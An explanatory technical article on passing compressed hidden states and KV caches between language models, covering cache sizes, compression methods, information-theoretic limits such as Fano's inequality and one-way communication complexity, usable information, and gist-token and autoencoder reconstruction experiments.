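# Compressed hidden states passed between models: what survives and what the receiver uses

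## What one model hands to another

Large language models usually exchange information as text. One model, the sender, writes a message, and another, the receiver, reads it and continues from there. Researchers have also built systems in which the sender passes on its internal vectors, the lists of numbers it computes while reading, instead of text. Such a latent message saves the time of writing and re-reading, and it may hold detail that a written message leaves out. However, people cannot read it, and it is often so large that engineers compress it. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, compares eighteen methods of this kind. How much of what the sender read survives in the compressed vectors is a separate question from what the receiver does with them, and distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of how the models work.

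### Tokens, hidden states and the cache

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that researchers in this field often use, has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, according to its configuration file. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a learned vector of 2,560 numbers. These vectors then pass through 36 layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. The vector that comes out of a layer is the token's hidden state at that layer, and it also has 2,560 numbers. Many papers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry and chooses the next token from those scores.

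Attention is the step that moves information between positions. At each layer the model computes three shorter vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query *q* with the key of every position up to and including its own, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

attention(*q*) = softmax(*qK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

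Here *K* and *V* are the stacked keys and values, and *d* is their width, which is 128 in Qwen3-4B. Attention lets a token near the end of a prompt pick up content from a token near the beginning. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Qwen's model card lists 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each set of keys and values. Across 36 layers, that makes 288 key-value groups.

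The key and value of a past token do not change as the text grows, because each position depends only on what came before it. The model therefore stores them in the KV cache. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the cache. In decoding, it then produces one token at a time, adding that token's keys and values and reading all the earlier ones. *Agent Primitives* (2026) builds on the fact that new tokens depend on the past only through the stored keys and values. If the receiver has the same weights as the sender, an engineer can join the sender's cache to the receiver's own, renumber the positions, and let the receiver continue approximately as if it had read the sender's prompt.

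### Four kinds of message and their sizes

Text is the message that works between any two models, since each looks up the words in its own embedding table.

A soft token is a vector placed where a word's embedding would go. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest kind, an average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word. A sender that gives "left" 60 percent and "right" 40 percent can then pass on a blend of the two, whereas in text it would have to choose one. Other soft tokens are learned through training and do not correspond to any mixture of words. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) traces these to 2021, when Li and Liang, and separately Lester and colleagues, trained a few vectors in front of a frozen model's input to steer it towards a task. Researchers later trained such vectors to hold the full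 content of a text.

The sender can also pass hidden states, such as the last token's state or the states at every position in some layer. These enter the receiver as soft tokens or are inserted into one of its middle layers. If the two models differ, a small trained module called an adapter usually converts the vectors first.

The largest message is the KV cache. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* that the sender computes its keys and values from its hidden states with its own projection matrices, which makes a cache more specific to the sender than a hidden state is.

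For Qwen3-4B, with 16 bits per number, the sizes come out as follows.

| Message | Per position | Size per position | Size for 500 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as token identifiers | one of 151,936 | 17.2 bits | 1.1 kB |
| Soft tokens | 2,560 numbers | 5.1 kB | 2.6 MB |
| Last-layer hidden states | 2,560 numbers | 5.1 kB | 2.6 MB |
| KV cache | 288 groups × (128 + 128) = 73,728 numbers | 147 kB | 74 MB |

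The cache for a 500-token prompt is thus nearly 70,000 times as large as the prompt. Sizes in actual experiments are of this order. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates 27 to 30 MB per example for caches passed between Qwen3 models, against 3 to 4 kB for the text messages in the system used for comparison. The 27 MB figure corresponds to 184 prompt tokens at 147 kB each. Cache size also depends on the architecture. In the newer Qwen3.5-4B, only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention, according to Qwen's model card, so only those 8 keep a cache that grows with each token.

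All of these sizes measure storage rather than information. Liu cites the gap between a token's 15 to 17 bits and a hidden state's raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits as a motive for latent communication, but the second figure is only storage capacity. A model that does no random sampling computes its hidden states from the input alone, so *Before the Choice* (2026) does not claim that they contain new information in the information-theoretic sense. A 500-token prompt can be written in about 8,600 bits, and the 74 MB cache computed from it contains no more information about the prompt than those bits do. However, the sender has already related the tokens to one another and to what it learned in training, and the receiver may not have to repeat that work.

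Before any compression, the vectors seem to keep the whole prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformers two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from the first token onward, trying candidates at each position until one reproduces the observed hidden state. Given the hidden states at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older model, it reconstructed all 100 of the 20-token test prompts without an error. Recovering the prompt from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they left finding an efficient way to do this to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly treats the problem as having a single correct answer that is difficult to compute.

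Text that the sender composes loses far more. Deng and colleagues describe it as a lossy projection of the internal state. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models that read images a scene of coloured shapes and asked for a one-word reply on whether it contained some object. They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from internal vectors. A probe on the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B predicted the object's colour with 85 percent accuracy, against 12 percent by chance. With only the two scores for "Yes" and "No", accuracy was 14 percent. A probe on the top 70 or so scores reached 85 percent again, so in this case most of the loss came in the last step, narrowing the scores down to a word. A one-word reply is an extreme case, and a longer one could have included the colour. Chen and colleagues add that a summary written by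 the sender can drop details, while forwarding the source input word for word drops nothing.

### Ways to make a message smaller

Most methods for shrinking a cache were developed to run a single model more efficiently, and engineers have since applied some of them to messages between models. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) groups these methods by which dimension of the cache they reduce.

The most direct way to shrink the cache is to keep fewer positions. The method scores each past token, usually by how much attention it has received, and deletes the keys and values of those with low scores. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) lists reported savings of about five- to eightfold for well-known methods of this type. One scheme for handoffs between agents, described in *KVMARK* (2026), keeps 10 to 20 percent of positions, which would reduce the example's 74 MB to between 7 and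 15 MB.

Another option is to keep keys and values for fewer layers or heads. An engineer can leave out some of the 288 groups, or a designer can build the model so that heads and layers share keys and values. Qwen3-4B shares them within each layer, with 8 key-value heads for 32 query heads. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) cites a method that shares across layers as well and compresses up to six times further than a design with a single key-value head per layer.

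A method can also shrink each vector instead of dropping whole vectors. Low-rank methods project the 128 numbers of a key or value onto fewer and expand them again when the model needs them. Colaco and Lahjouji put the saving at about half for one that works on existing models. Lower-precision methods keep the same count of numbers but store each in fewer bits. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) cites one method that saved about 75 percent of memory at 4 bits with almost no loss of quality, and another that had no measurable loss at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5. A variant, vector quantisation, replaces a group of numbers with an index into a learned codebook.

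Learned summary vectors compress the most. In the original version, the trainer appends a few extra tokens, called gist tokens, to a prompt and blocks later tokens from attending to the prompt itself, so any information they need from it has to pass through the gist tokens. Some systems compress a passage into a single vector.

Combining these cuts, by keeping a tenth of the positions and storing them at 4 bits, would shrink the 74 MB to under 2 MB. Colaco and Lahjouji say researchers have largely not explored whether the losses add up, compound or partly cancel. They also warn that the reported savings come from different set-ups and cannot be compared directly. Their main worry is that a method that decides what to keep before anyone asks a question, and cannot recover what it dropped, will eventually discard something the question needs. Methods that look almost lossless on summarisation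 do much worse when the task is to retrieve an exact detail.

### Present, usable, used

Suppose the sender reads a page of building notes, and one line gives the side door's code as 4917. The sender passes a compressed latent message to the receiver, which must open the door by typing four digits.

Even a tiny message has room for the code, which is one of 10,000 possibilities and so takes 13.3 bits, fewer than a single token identifier. But if the compressor ran before anyone mentioned a door, it may have deleted the positions that held the code, and then no decoder can recover it from the message.

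If the code is present, can this receiver use it? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. By the ordinary mathematics of information it is full of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, yet a reader without the key learns nothing. Their remedy is to define information relative to a family *V* of predictors that the reader is able to run. Let H_V(*Y*) be the lowest average error, in bits of log loss, that any predictor in the family achieves on *Y* without the message, and H_V(*Y*|*X*) the lowest with the message *X*. The usable information is the difference:

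I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y*|*X*)

If all four-digit door codes are equally likely, the receiver gets 13.3 bits of usable information from the message if it can decode the digits and zero from the same message if it cannot. The receiver may come from a different model family, with weights that use different directions in the vectors from the ones that encode the digits in the sender. A probe trained on the sender's vectors could then recover the code 4917 every time while the receiver typed random digits.

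Even within one model, hidden states can contain information that the output step doesn't yet use. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) followed Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, and found that early in training the hidden states already encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output step expressed it. Applying the output step from the end of training to unchanged early hidden states of Pythia-1B raised accuracy on subject-verb agreement from 80 to 92.5 percent, although the size of the gain depended on how the two were aligned. An adapter can play a similar part between two models, so what a receiver uses always depends on the particular receiver and any adapter it has.

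A receiver may be able to recover the code from a message and still not use it. Suppose it answers 4917 when asked for the side door's code. When it has to open the door, it might instead type 2260, last month's code, because that code is in its own instructions. Or it might type 4917 because the code is written on the keypad, without using the message. The second case causes more trouble for researchers because the door opens and they wrongly credit the message.

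*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case like the first. On trials where a model had output the wrong value from about fifty candidates, a probe on its final layer still found the correct one 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites similar research on human vision, in which scientists could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. The paper recommends linking any information found upstream to what happens downstream. For a latent message, that means changing the message and checking whether the receiver's output changes.

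### Receivers that see the source and receivers that do not

In many experiments the receiver gets the source input as well as the latent message, so a correct answer is weaker evidence that it used the message. It may have answered from the input alone. Chen and colleagues measured how much access to the input matters. They used Qwen3-4B as both sender and receiver, so they needed no adapter, and set all but a chosen number of the message's 288 key-value groups to zero.

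When the receiver also saw the problem, it solved 88.3 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 10 of the cache's 288 groups, and 91.7 percent with all of them. Ten groups picked at random did just as well, at 88.4 percent. The receiver probably solved most of these problems from its own copy of the question, so the scores don't show that the cache can be compressed almost thirtyfold with little loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues also scored a receiver with no message, but they don't use those scores to estimate the message's benefit because they come from separate runs. When the receiver saw only the message, without the question, accuracy stayed low up to 150 groups, then reached 83.4 percent at 250 and 88.0 percent at 288. Those groups were chosen by one particular ranking, and a different selection might need fewer.

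In many practical uses, the receiver falls between these extremes and has part of the evidence. In another of their experiments, two senders each read and encoded a different supporting document before any question existed. The receiver later got the question, along with other documents that did not contain the needed evidence.

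## Mathematical limits on a compressed message

Each of those senders had to encode its document without knowing which question the receiver would get. Information theory and communication complexity (the branch of computer science that studies how many bits two parties must exchange) both set limits on what a message of a given size can do under that condition. The limits hold for any sender and receiver, however well trained, because they depend only on how many different messages the sender could produce.

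### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a quantity *Y* with probabilities *p*(*y*), it is H(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*). If all values are equally likely, this is the logarithm of their number, which gives the 13.3 bits for a four-digit door code. The conditional entropy H(*Y*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains, on average, once someone knows *Z*. Mutual information is the reduction:

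I(*Y*; *Z*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*Z*)

A message that reveals only the first two digits of the four-digit door code leaves 100 possibilities, or 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Its mutual information with the code is also 6.6 bits, because the two digits it reveals had 100 possible values too. A message of *B* bits can never have more than *B* bits of mutual information with anything.

Now suppose the sender computes its message *Z* from a source *X* alone, and the receiver computes its answer *Ŷ* from *Z* alone. The data-processing inequality then holds:

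I(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ I(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

Each step can lose information about *Y* but cannot add any. If the compressor dropped the last two digits, no adapter or later layer can recover them. The inequality does not apply when the receiver has a second source, such as the code written on the keypad.

### From message size to error rate

Colaco and Lahjouji treat every kind of memory compression as a rate-distortion problem, in which the designer trades the size of a stored version (the rate) against the errors it causes (the distortion). They use the letter H both for the history, when it stands alone, and for entropy, when brackets follow. The history *H* is everything the sender has read. A compressor *C* turns it into a message *Z* of at most *B* bits. The receiver *U* gets the message and a query *Q* and produces *Ŷ*, while the correct answer is *Y*. The designer wants to

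minimise E[loss(*U*(*C*(*H*), *Q*), *Y*)] subject to size(*Z*) ≤ *B*

If all that matters is whether an answer is right, the distortion is the probability of error, *P*ₑ. Fano's inequality relates that probability to information. In *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, Scarlett and Cevher (2019) call the inequality the oldest information-theoretic tool for proving that something is impossible, and arguably the most versatile.

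The derivation takes two steps. Imagine someone who knows the query and the receiver's answer and wants to find out the correct one. They first ask whether the receiver was right, which yields at most one bit. If it was right, they are done. If it was wrong, which happens with probability *P*ₑ, at most log₂|𝒴| bits of uncertainty remain, where |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. Therefore

H(*Y*|*Ŷ*, *Q*) ≤ 1 + *P*ₑ log₂|𝒴|

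By the data-processing inequality, the receiver's answer cannot contain more than *B* bits about the correct one, so H(*Y*|*Ŷ*, *Q*) is at least H(*Y*|*Q*) − *B*. Putting the two together gives Colaco and Lahjouji's bound:

*P*ₑ ≥ (H(*Y*|*Q*) − *B* − 1) / log₂|𝒴|

For a ten-digit code with all ten billion values equally likely, H(*Y*|*Q*) and log₂|𝒴| are both about 33.2 bits. With a 16-bit message, the bound is (33.2 − 16 − 1) / 33.2, so the receiver's error rate is at least about 49 percent.

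The true error rate is far higher than Fano's bound, because 16 bits can distinguish only 65,536 messages, which leaves more than 99.999 percent of the codes out of reach. Fano's inequality does not account for this limit because it uses only the average amount of information. A scheme that delivered the whole code 48 percent of the time and nothing otherwise would also average 16 bits, and its error rate would be close to the bound, but a fixed limit of 16 bits rules it out. The bound is therefore a valid minimum for the error rate, but a poor estimate of it when the answer is a single exact value.

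### Compressing before the question arrives

The bound also assumes that all *B* bits of the message can help answer whichever question arrives. A compressor that runs before the question is known cannot devote every bit to that question, because it has to prepare for every question that might come. Colaco and Lahjouji claim that this reduces the effective number of bits to roughly *B* − H(*Q*), where H(*Q*) is the entropy of the query. They give no derivation, and a simple case contradicts the claim.

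Suppose a building has 100 doors, each with its own random four-digit code, and the receiver will have to open one of them, with every door equally likely. A compressor that knows which door needs 13.3 bits. One that doesn't know must include all 100 codes, which takes 1,329 bits. The paper's rule adds only the entropy of the query, which is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so by that rule 20 bits should be enough. Not knowing the door actually adds about 1,316 bits, some 200 times the predicted 6.6.

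H(*Q*) is the number of bits the receiver needs to tell the sender which door it is standing at, not the number that early compression adds. If the system has a channel for that, the receiver can send 6.6 bits and the sender can reply with 13.3, replacing a message of 1,329 bits. H(*Q*) can also overstate what early compression adds. If all 100 doors share one code, compressing early adds no bits, although the query still has 6.6 bits of entropy. So Colaco and Lahjouji are right that early compression can require more bits, but how many more depends on how many independent answers the message has to cover.

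For independent facts, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, give the trade-off between memory and error. They study facts that a model stores in its weights, but the formula applies to any memory of *B* bits. If *M* facts with *K* equally likely answers each share the memory, there are *B*/*M* bits per fact, and the average error rate *D* must satisfy

log₂ *K* − h(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1) ≤ *B*/*M*

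Here h(*D*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *D*. A 500-bit message about the 100 doors has 5 bits per code, so the error rate is at least 55 percent by the formula. Storing 37 codes in full and guessing the rest gets 63 percent wrong. A compressor given the door in advance would need 14 bits and make no mistakes. These figures favor the early compressor, because Wang and colleagues assume the receiver can tell which part of the memory belongs to which fact without using any of the message's bits.

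*The risk of KV cache compression* (Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the cache itself. Its queries are the query vectors that later tokens use in attention, rather than questions from a user. The budget limits key-value pairs instead of bits, so a compressor may keep at most *K* pairs and give them new weights. The error is the average squared difference between the attention outputs from the full cache and the compressed one.

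A compressor that knows the distribution of future query vectors can do much better than one that doesn't. If attention can single out individual tokens, there are caches of 2*K* key-value pairs that an informed compressor can cut in half with no error. On the same caches, any uninformed compressor must do badly for some distribution of queries, because later tokens may read only half the pairs and the compressor has to guess which half. In the worst cases, its error is as large as the size of the value vectors allows, up to a constant factor. Without information about the queries, no method can guarantee a better rate of error than random sampling from the cache.

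A small experiment by Haverbeck and colleagues shows how far worst cases can be from typical ones. With its full cache of up to 130,944 positions, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 37.0 percent of a set of multiple-choice questions about very long documents. With 6,152 positions chosen by random sampling, it answered 34.3 percent correctly, and with the best of their own methods, 37.0 percent. Three published methods scored between 32.4 and 35.2 percent. The standard errors are about 4.6 points, so the test cannot distinguish between any of these results, and Haverbeck and colleagues call for more validation.

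### The smallest adequate summary

The Fano bound in the form above gives no limit for yes-or-no questions, because H(*Y*|*Q*) is then at most one bit and the right-hand side is never positive. But a message may have to support thousands of different yes-or-no questions, and communication complexity covers that case. Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describe the one-way model, in which Alice and Bob each have an input. Alice sends a single message that depends only on her input, and Bob must compute some function of both inputs from the message and his own input. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that suffices, either always or with a given error rate.

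Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context Compaction Theory* that this length is also the size of the smallest adequate summary. They study AI agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and must shorten the record of their work when it exceeds the model's input limit. This shortening is called compaction.

The proof matches each part of a compaction method to a part of a one-way protocol. A compaction method has a condenser, which maps the history to a message of at most *B* bits, and an interpreter, which maps the message and a query to an answer. In a one-way protocol, Alice maps her input to a message, and Bob maps the message and his input to an answer. If Alice holds the history and Bob holds the query, her function is the condenser and his is the interpreter. Every compaction method is therefore a protocol with the same message length and the same error on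 every input, and vice versa. If the methods use random choices, the argument applies to each fixed choice of random bits, and averaging over the bits extends it to randomized methods. So the smallest budget that achieves a given target error is the same for compaction methods and protocols, whether the target is for the average case or the worst case.

The equivalence holds almost by definition, and it lets us apply known results about protocols. Suppose the history is a list of *n* yes-or-no facts and the query asks about one of them. If Alice sent only *n* − 1 bits, she would have 2ⁿ⁻¹ messages for 2ⁿ possible histories, so at least two histories would produce the same message. Those histories differ in at least one fact, and Bob would give the same answer about that fact for both, so he would be wrong for one of them. Perfect accuracy therefore requires *n* bits, even though the answer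 is a single bit and the query has an entropy of only log₂ *n*.

Tolerating mistakes reduces the number of bits a message needs. But for 1,024 facts and an error rate of one third, the formula from Wang and colleagues still requires about 84 bits, while the H(*Q*) rule would allow 11 bits even for perfect accuracy.

Some practical questions leave almost no room for compression. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has recorded which software packages a project depends on, and a user who later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Because the list could consist of any single package, a summary that always gives the right answer must encode the whole set of dependencies, which takes about as many bits as storing the names uncompressed.

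They also name two limits of the equivalence. First, it covers information but not computation, so a budget that suffices in principle may be useless to a language model that cannot carry out the decoding. (More computation cannot get around the lower bounds.) Second, it assumes that whoever picks the query has not seen the message. The theorem does not cover an adversary who reads the message and then asks about what is missing.

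### Selecting and rewriting

Some compaction methods select a subset of the original items, and others rewrite them into something new. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that selection can need more space than rewriting. For example, a history might contain some subset of *n* possible items, where *n* is a power of two and each item takes log₂ *n* bits to store. The query is which items the history contains. A method that can rewrite needs *n* bits, one to mark each possible item as present or absent.

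A selecting method can only keep items that are in the history. To answer without error, it must keep a different selection for each possible history. There are exactly as many selections as histories, so it must use every selection, including the full set of *n* items. Only the history containing all *n* items allows that selection, so for that history the method must keep everything, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. With 1,024 possible items, that is 10,240 bits, compared with 1,024 bits for a message that uses one bit per item to mark whether it is present.

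Deleting positions from a KV cache is a form of selection, while gist tokens are a form of rewriting. The theorem may overstate selection's disadvantage for caches, because the keys and values at the remaining positions already include information that attention gathered from earlier tokens. Deleting a position can therefore lose less than deleting the corresponding word.

### A deployed summariser on 15,000 web addresses

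The equivalence lets researchers compare a working system with the theoretical optimum. Tirmazi and colleagues did this for the compaction endpoint of Anthropic's Claude API, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, using Claude Opus 4.8. They placed 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, in the conversation and triggered compaction. In the prompt, they told the model that it would later have to judge whether given strings were on the list, and that it could use whatever representation worked best. They then asked 200 of these questions with only the summary in the model's input. Half were about addresses on the list and half about others from the same dataset. They ran the test three times with different samples.

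The error rates were 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent, no better than guessing. In a control run with the full list in the input and no compaction, the same model got 2 percent of the questions wrong, so compaction caused the failure. The summaries describe the general character of the list (phishing pages, genealogy sites, a good deal about Montreal) and include an acknowledgement that the model will have to judge by plausibility.

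A natural baseline is a Bloom filter, a bit array built for membership questions. A program records an item by setting the bits at several positions computed from it, and looks an item up by checking whether all of its bits are set. The filter never misses a recorded item but sometimes reports an unrecorded item as recorded. The summaries came to about 14 kilobits, less than one bit per address, and a Bloom filter of that size gets about a third of the questions wrong. Tirmazi and colleagues give a theoretical minimum error rate of about 26 percent for this size.

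No 14-kilobit message could have done well, so the failure is partly due to how little the model wrote. A Bloom filter with a 1 percent false positive rate needs about 1.44 × 15,000 × log₂ 100 bits, or 18 kB, roughly ten times the length of the summaries. It is not known whether a language model could read a Bloom filter placed in its input. Tirmazi and colleagues stress that they tested only one endpoint, on one kind of question, at one time.

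This endpoint passes a written summary, not hidden states. The lower bounds apply to both, because the proofs depend only on the number of possible messages, not on whether the bits encode letters or vector entries. A 14-kilobit latent message would have the same 26 percent minimum.

### Why bit counts rarely bind for vectors

Haris and Onak (2025) also give a direct proof for caches in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*. In their setup, Alice holds a table of *n* rows with *d* bits each. She stores each row as a value vector and pairs it with one of *n* nearly perpendicular keys that she and Bob agreed on beforehand. To read a bit in row *i*, Bob uses a large multiple of key *i* as his query. The softmax then puts almost all its weight on that position, so the attention output is close to row *i*. Anything that reproduces the attention outputs, even approximately, therefore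 lets Bob recover any bit in the table and must take up on the order of *nd* bits. The proof requires *d* to be at least a constant times log *n*.

That is a worst case, in which the keys and values are arbitrary. The 74 MB cache in the 500-token example is computed from only about 8,600 bits of text. Haris and Onak's limit therefore applies to methods that treat the cache as arbitrary numbers, but it does not set a minimum size for a message about a particular text.

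Vectors have a large capacity compared with the information in a text. A single hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nominally enough for more than 1,900 ten-digit codes or about 3,800 tokens. Three such vectors could hold the 18 kB Bloom filter. With *B* that large, the Fano bound is negative for almost any question about a page of text. Experiments are needed to determine how many of those bits a model can actually fill.

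Mutual information is no more helpful for uncompressed vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states. When they do, the mutual information between prompt and state equals the entropy of the prompt, which is the maximum, whether the receiver can read the state easily or not at all.

When the message does lose information, the amount is hard to measure. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a small model summarises a document for a larger one. They estimated the mutual information between document and summary by comparing the summary's probability given its own document with its average probability given each of *N* documents. By this measure, summaries from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model carried 5.5 times as many bits per token as those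 from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The model receiving the summaries also gave answers that were 1.6 times as accurate when it used those from the 7-billion-parameter model.

However, the estimate cannot exceed log *N*, because it only measures how well the summary identifies its document among the *N*. With 100 patient records, the maximum is 6.6 bits. A summary that made clear which patient it described would reach that maximum even if it omitted every drug dose. Some of He and colleagues' larger models leveled off at the maximum.

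### Usable information

Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, avoids both problems because it depends on the family *V* of predictors that the reader can run. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can increase the usable information in a message.

Processing a message can increase the information a receiver can use without increasing the mutual information between the message and the answer. Let the message be two random bits, *a* and *b*, and let the answer be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The message determines the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. Suppose the receiver can only compute a weighted sum of the two bits and turn it into a probability. No choice of weights beats a constant guess of 50 percent, because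 each bit alone is unrelated to the answer, so the usable information for this receiver is zero. If a processing step then replaces the pair with a single bit that is 1 when *a* and *b* differ, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

Decryption makes the information in an intercepted message easier to extract, and Xu and colleagues see the layers of a neural network as doing the same. A sender's computation can likewise help a receiver that already has the text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, without reference to a particular task. The measure separates learnable structure from content that merely looks random to such an observer, such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator.

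An adapter between two models is a processing step of this kind. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) analyse a trained adapter that feeds one model's vectors into the frozen output stage of another. They compare the output stage's loss through the best available adapter with its loss on its own model's vectors. Any excess is usable information that the second model's vectors provide but the first model's vectors do not provide through the available adapters. If the output stage has a loss of 0.2 bits per answer on its own model's vectors and 0.9 bits through the best adapter, 0.7 bits per answer are missing.

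The result depends on which adapters are allowed. Two sets of vectors can look different when the adapter is limited to a rotation but equivalent when it can be a more flexible map. The measure is also directional, so an adapter that works from model A to model B is no evidence that one exists from B to A. A very flexible adapter can compute the answer itself and pass it to the receiver, in which case the score reflects the adapter's ability more than the receiver's.

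Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, at least for simple families. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from a sample approaches the true value at a rate that depends on the complexity of *V*. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. Richer families need more data because they can fit random patterns in the sample.

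The definition of usable information requires the family of predictors to include the option of ignoring the message, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A real receiver with fixed weights, as used in experiments, is a single predictor and has no such guarantee. It may do much worse than the best predictor in any family it belongs to, and an unfamiliar vector in its input can cause it to make more errors than it would with no message.

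## Reconstruction and recall from a few vectors

Designers therefore usually train a compressor using the model that will read its output. They can then test directly what survives by giving that model only the compressed vectors and having it write out the original text. In most of these studies, the sender and receiver are copies of one model because the aim was to shorten that model's own prompts.

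### Gist tokens

Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, taught a model to compress instructions by changing little more than its attention mask, the table that sets which earlier positions each token can read. A typical training example has an instruction such as "Translate this to French", an input and the desired output. They insert one or more gist tokens between the instruction and the input, and block the input and the output from attending to the instruction. The model learns to predict the output, as in ordinary instruction training. This adjusts the weights until the gist tokens' keys and values hold the information needed to produce the output. Afterwards an engineer can run an instruction through the model once, store the gist tokens' keys and values at every layer, and discard the rest.

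Mu and colleagues also describe this as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. With *t* for the instruction, *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *G*(*t*) for the stored keys and values, the quantity to minimise is

E[KL(*p*(*y*|*t*, *x*) ‖ *p*_G(*y*|*G*(*t*), *x*))]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the model's answers differ when it is given the gist instead of the full instruction. Minimizing this difference rewards preserving the instruction's wording only when an answer depends on it.

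A single gist token was enough for short instructions. On hand-written instructions averaging 26 tokens, ChatGPT judged LLaMA-7B's answers from one gist token better than those of a model that read the full instruction in 45.8 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would be parity. A model that never saw the instruction won 22.2 percent. Ten gist tokens did no better than one, and sometimes did worse. Mu and colleagues describe some failures where the model had to copy wording exactly. For example, one instruction listed categories for a news headline, and a second model, FLAN-T5-XXL, answered "Culture" from its gist token instead of "Arts & Culture".

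The method works poorly on longer texts. Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, trained Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about passages averaging from 163 to 3,475 tokens. Even with one gist token for every text token, and so no compression, the model did noticeably worse than with the text itself. On two of the datasets it did about as badly as with no text. Averaging each group of neighbouring activations worked better, with roughly half the error rate of gist tokens on three datasets.

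Petrov and colleagues trace the problem to three causes. Later tokens receive the gist's content one layer later than they would have in the original model. The same weights have to learn both to copy text and to answer questions. Nothing in the design directs each gist token to its own stretch of the text. Fixing the one-layer delay alone made little difference. Their replacement, GistPool, fixes the delay, gives the compressor its own weights, and spreads the gist tokens evenly through the text. It outperformed both gist tokens and averaging. The failure at a ratio of one to one shows that space was not the limit, since the message had more than enough room and training had not taught the model to use it.

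### Compressors that train on restoring the text

A compressor can also train on the reconstruction task itself. The best-known design is the In-context Autoencoder, or ICAE, from Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*. Its encoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights (a technique called LoRA). The encoder reads a text of tokens *w*₁ … *w*_L followed by *k* special memory tokens, and its final vectors at those *k* positions, *m*₁ … *m*_k, become the message. An unmodified Llama receives them as soft tokens, followed by a marker that signals it to restore the text. Training minimises the negative log-probability of the original tokens:

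L = −Σᵢ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *m*₁ … *m*_k, *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁)

A second loss has the same form, but its target is the passage that followed the text in the source document. Ge and colleagues added it because they expected training on restoration alone to generalise poorly. In the final stage, the target is the answer to a prompt about the text. Only the encoder's added weights and the memory tokens' embeddings are trained at any stage, so the receiver is unchanged.

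With 128 vectors for about 500 tokens, the median restored text scored over 98 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The median text matched the original exactly for nearly the first 60 percent of its length. Restoration was much worse with 64 or 32 vectors. The errors tended to be plausible substitutions, such as "The experimental evidence proves" for "The results prove". Ge and colleagues compare this to the way people misremember a text. The receiver may instead have filled gaps with likely English.

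Their test on unusual text partly supports that reading. They compressed 512-token texts of three kinds into 128 vectors each. Ordinary text scored 99.3 on BLEU, text made by replacing each token with the next entry in the vocabulary scored 3.5, and random tokens scored 0.2. The vectors still held information about the random text, as its loss of 4.55 per token shows, but BLEU misses partial information because it only counts tokens that come out right. If that loss is in the usual natural-logarithm units, the receiver gave the correct token a probability of about 1 percent (as a geometric average), more than 300 times the probability from a uniform guess over Llama's 32,000 vocabulary entries. By this estimate, the vectors conveyed roughly 4,300 bits about a random text. An ordinary text of the same length needs less than half as many, because Llama can predict so much of it unaided.

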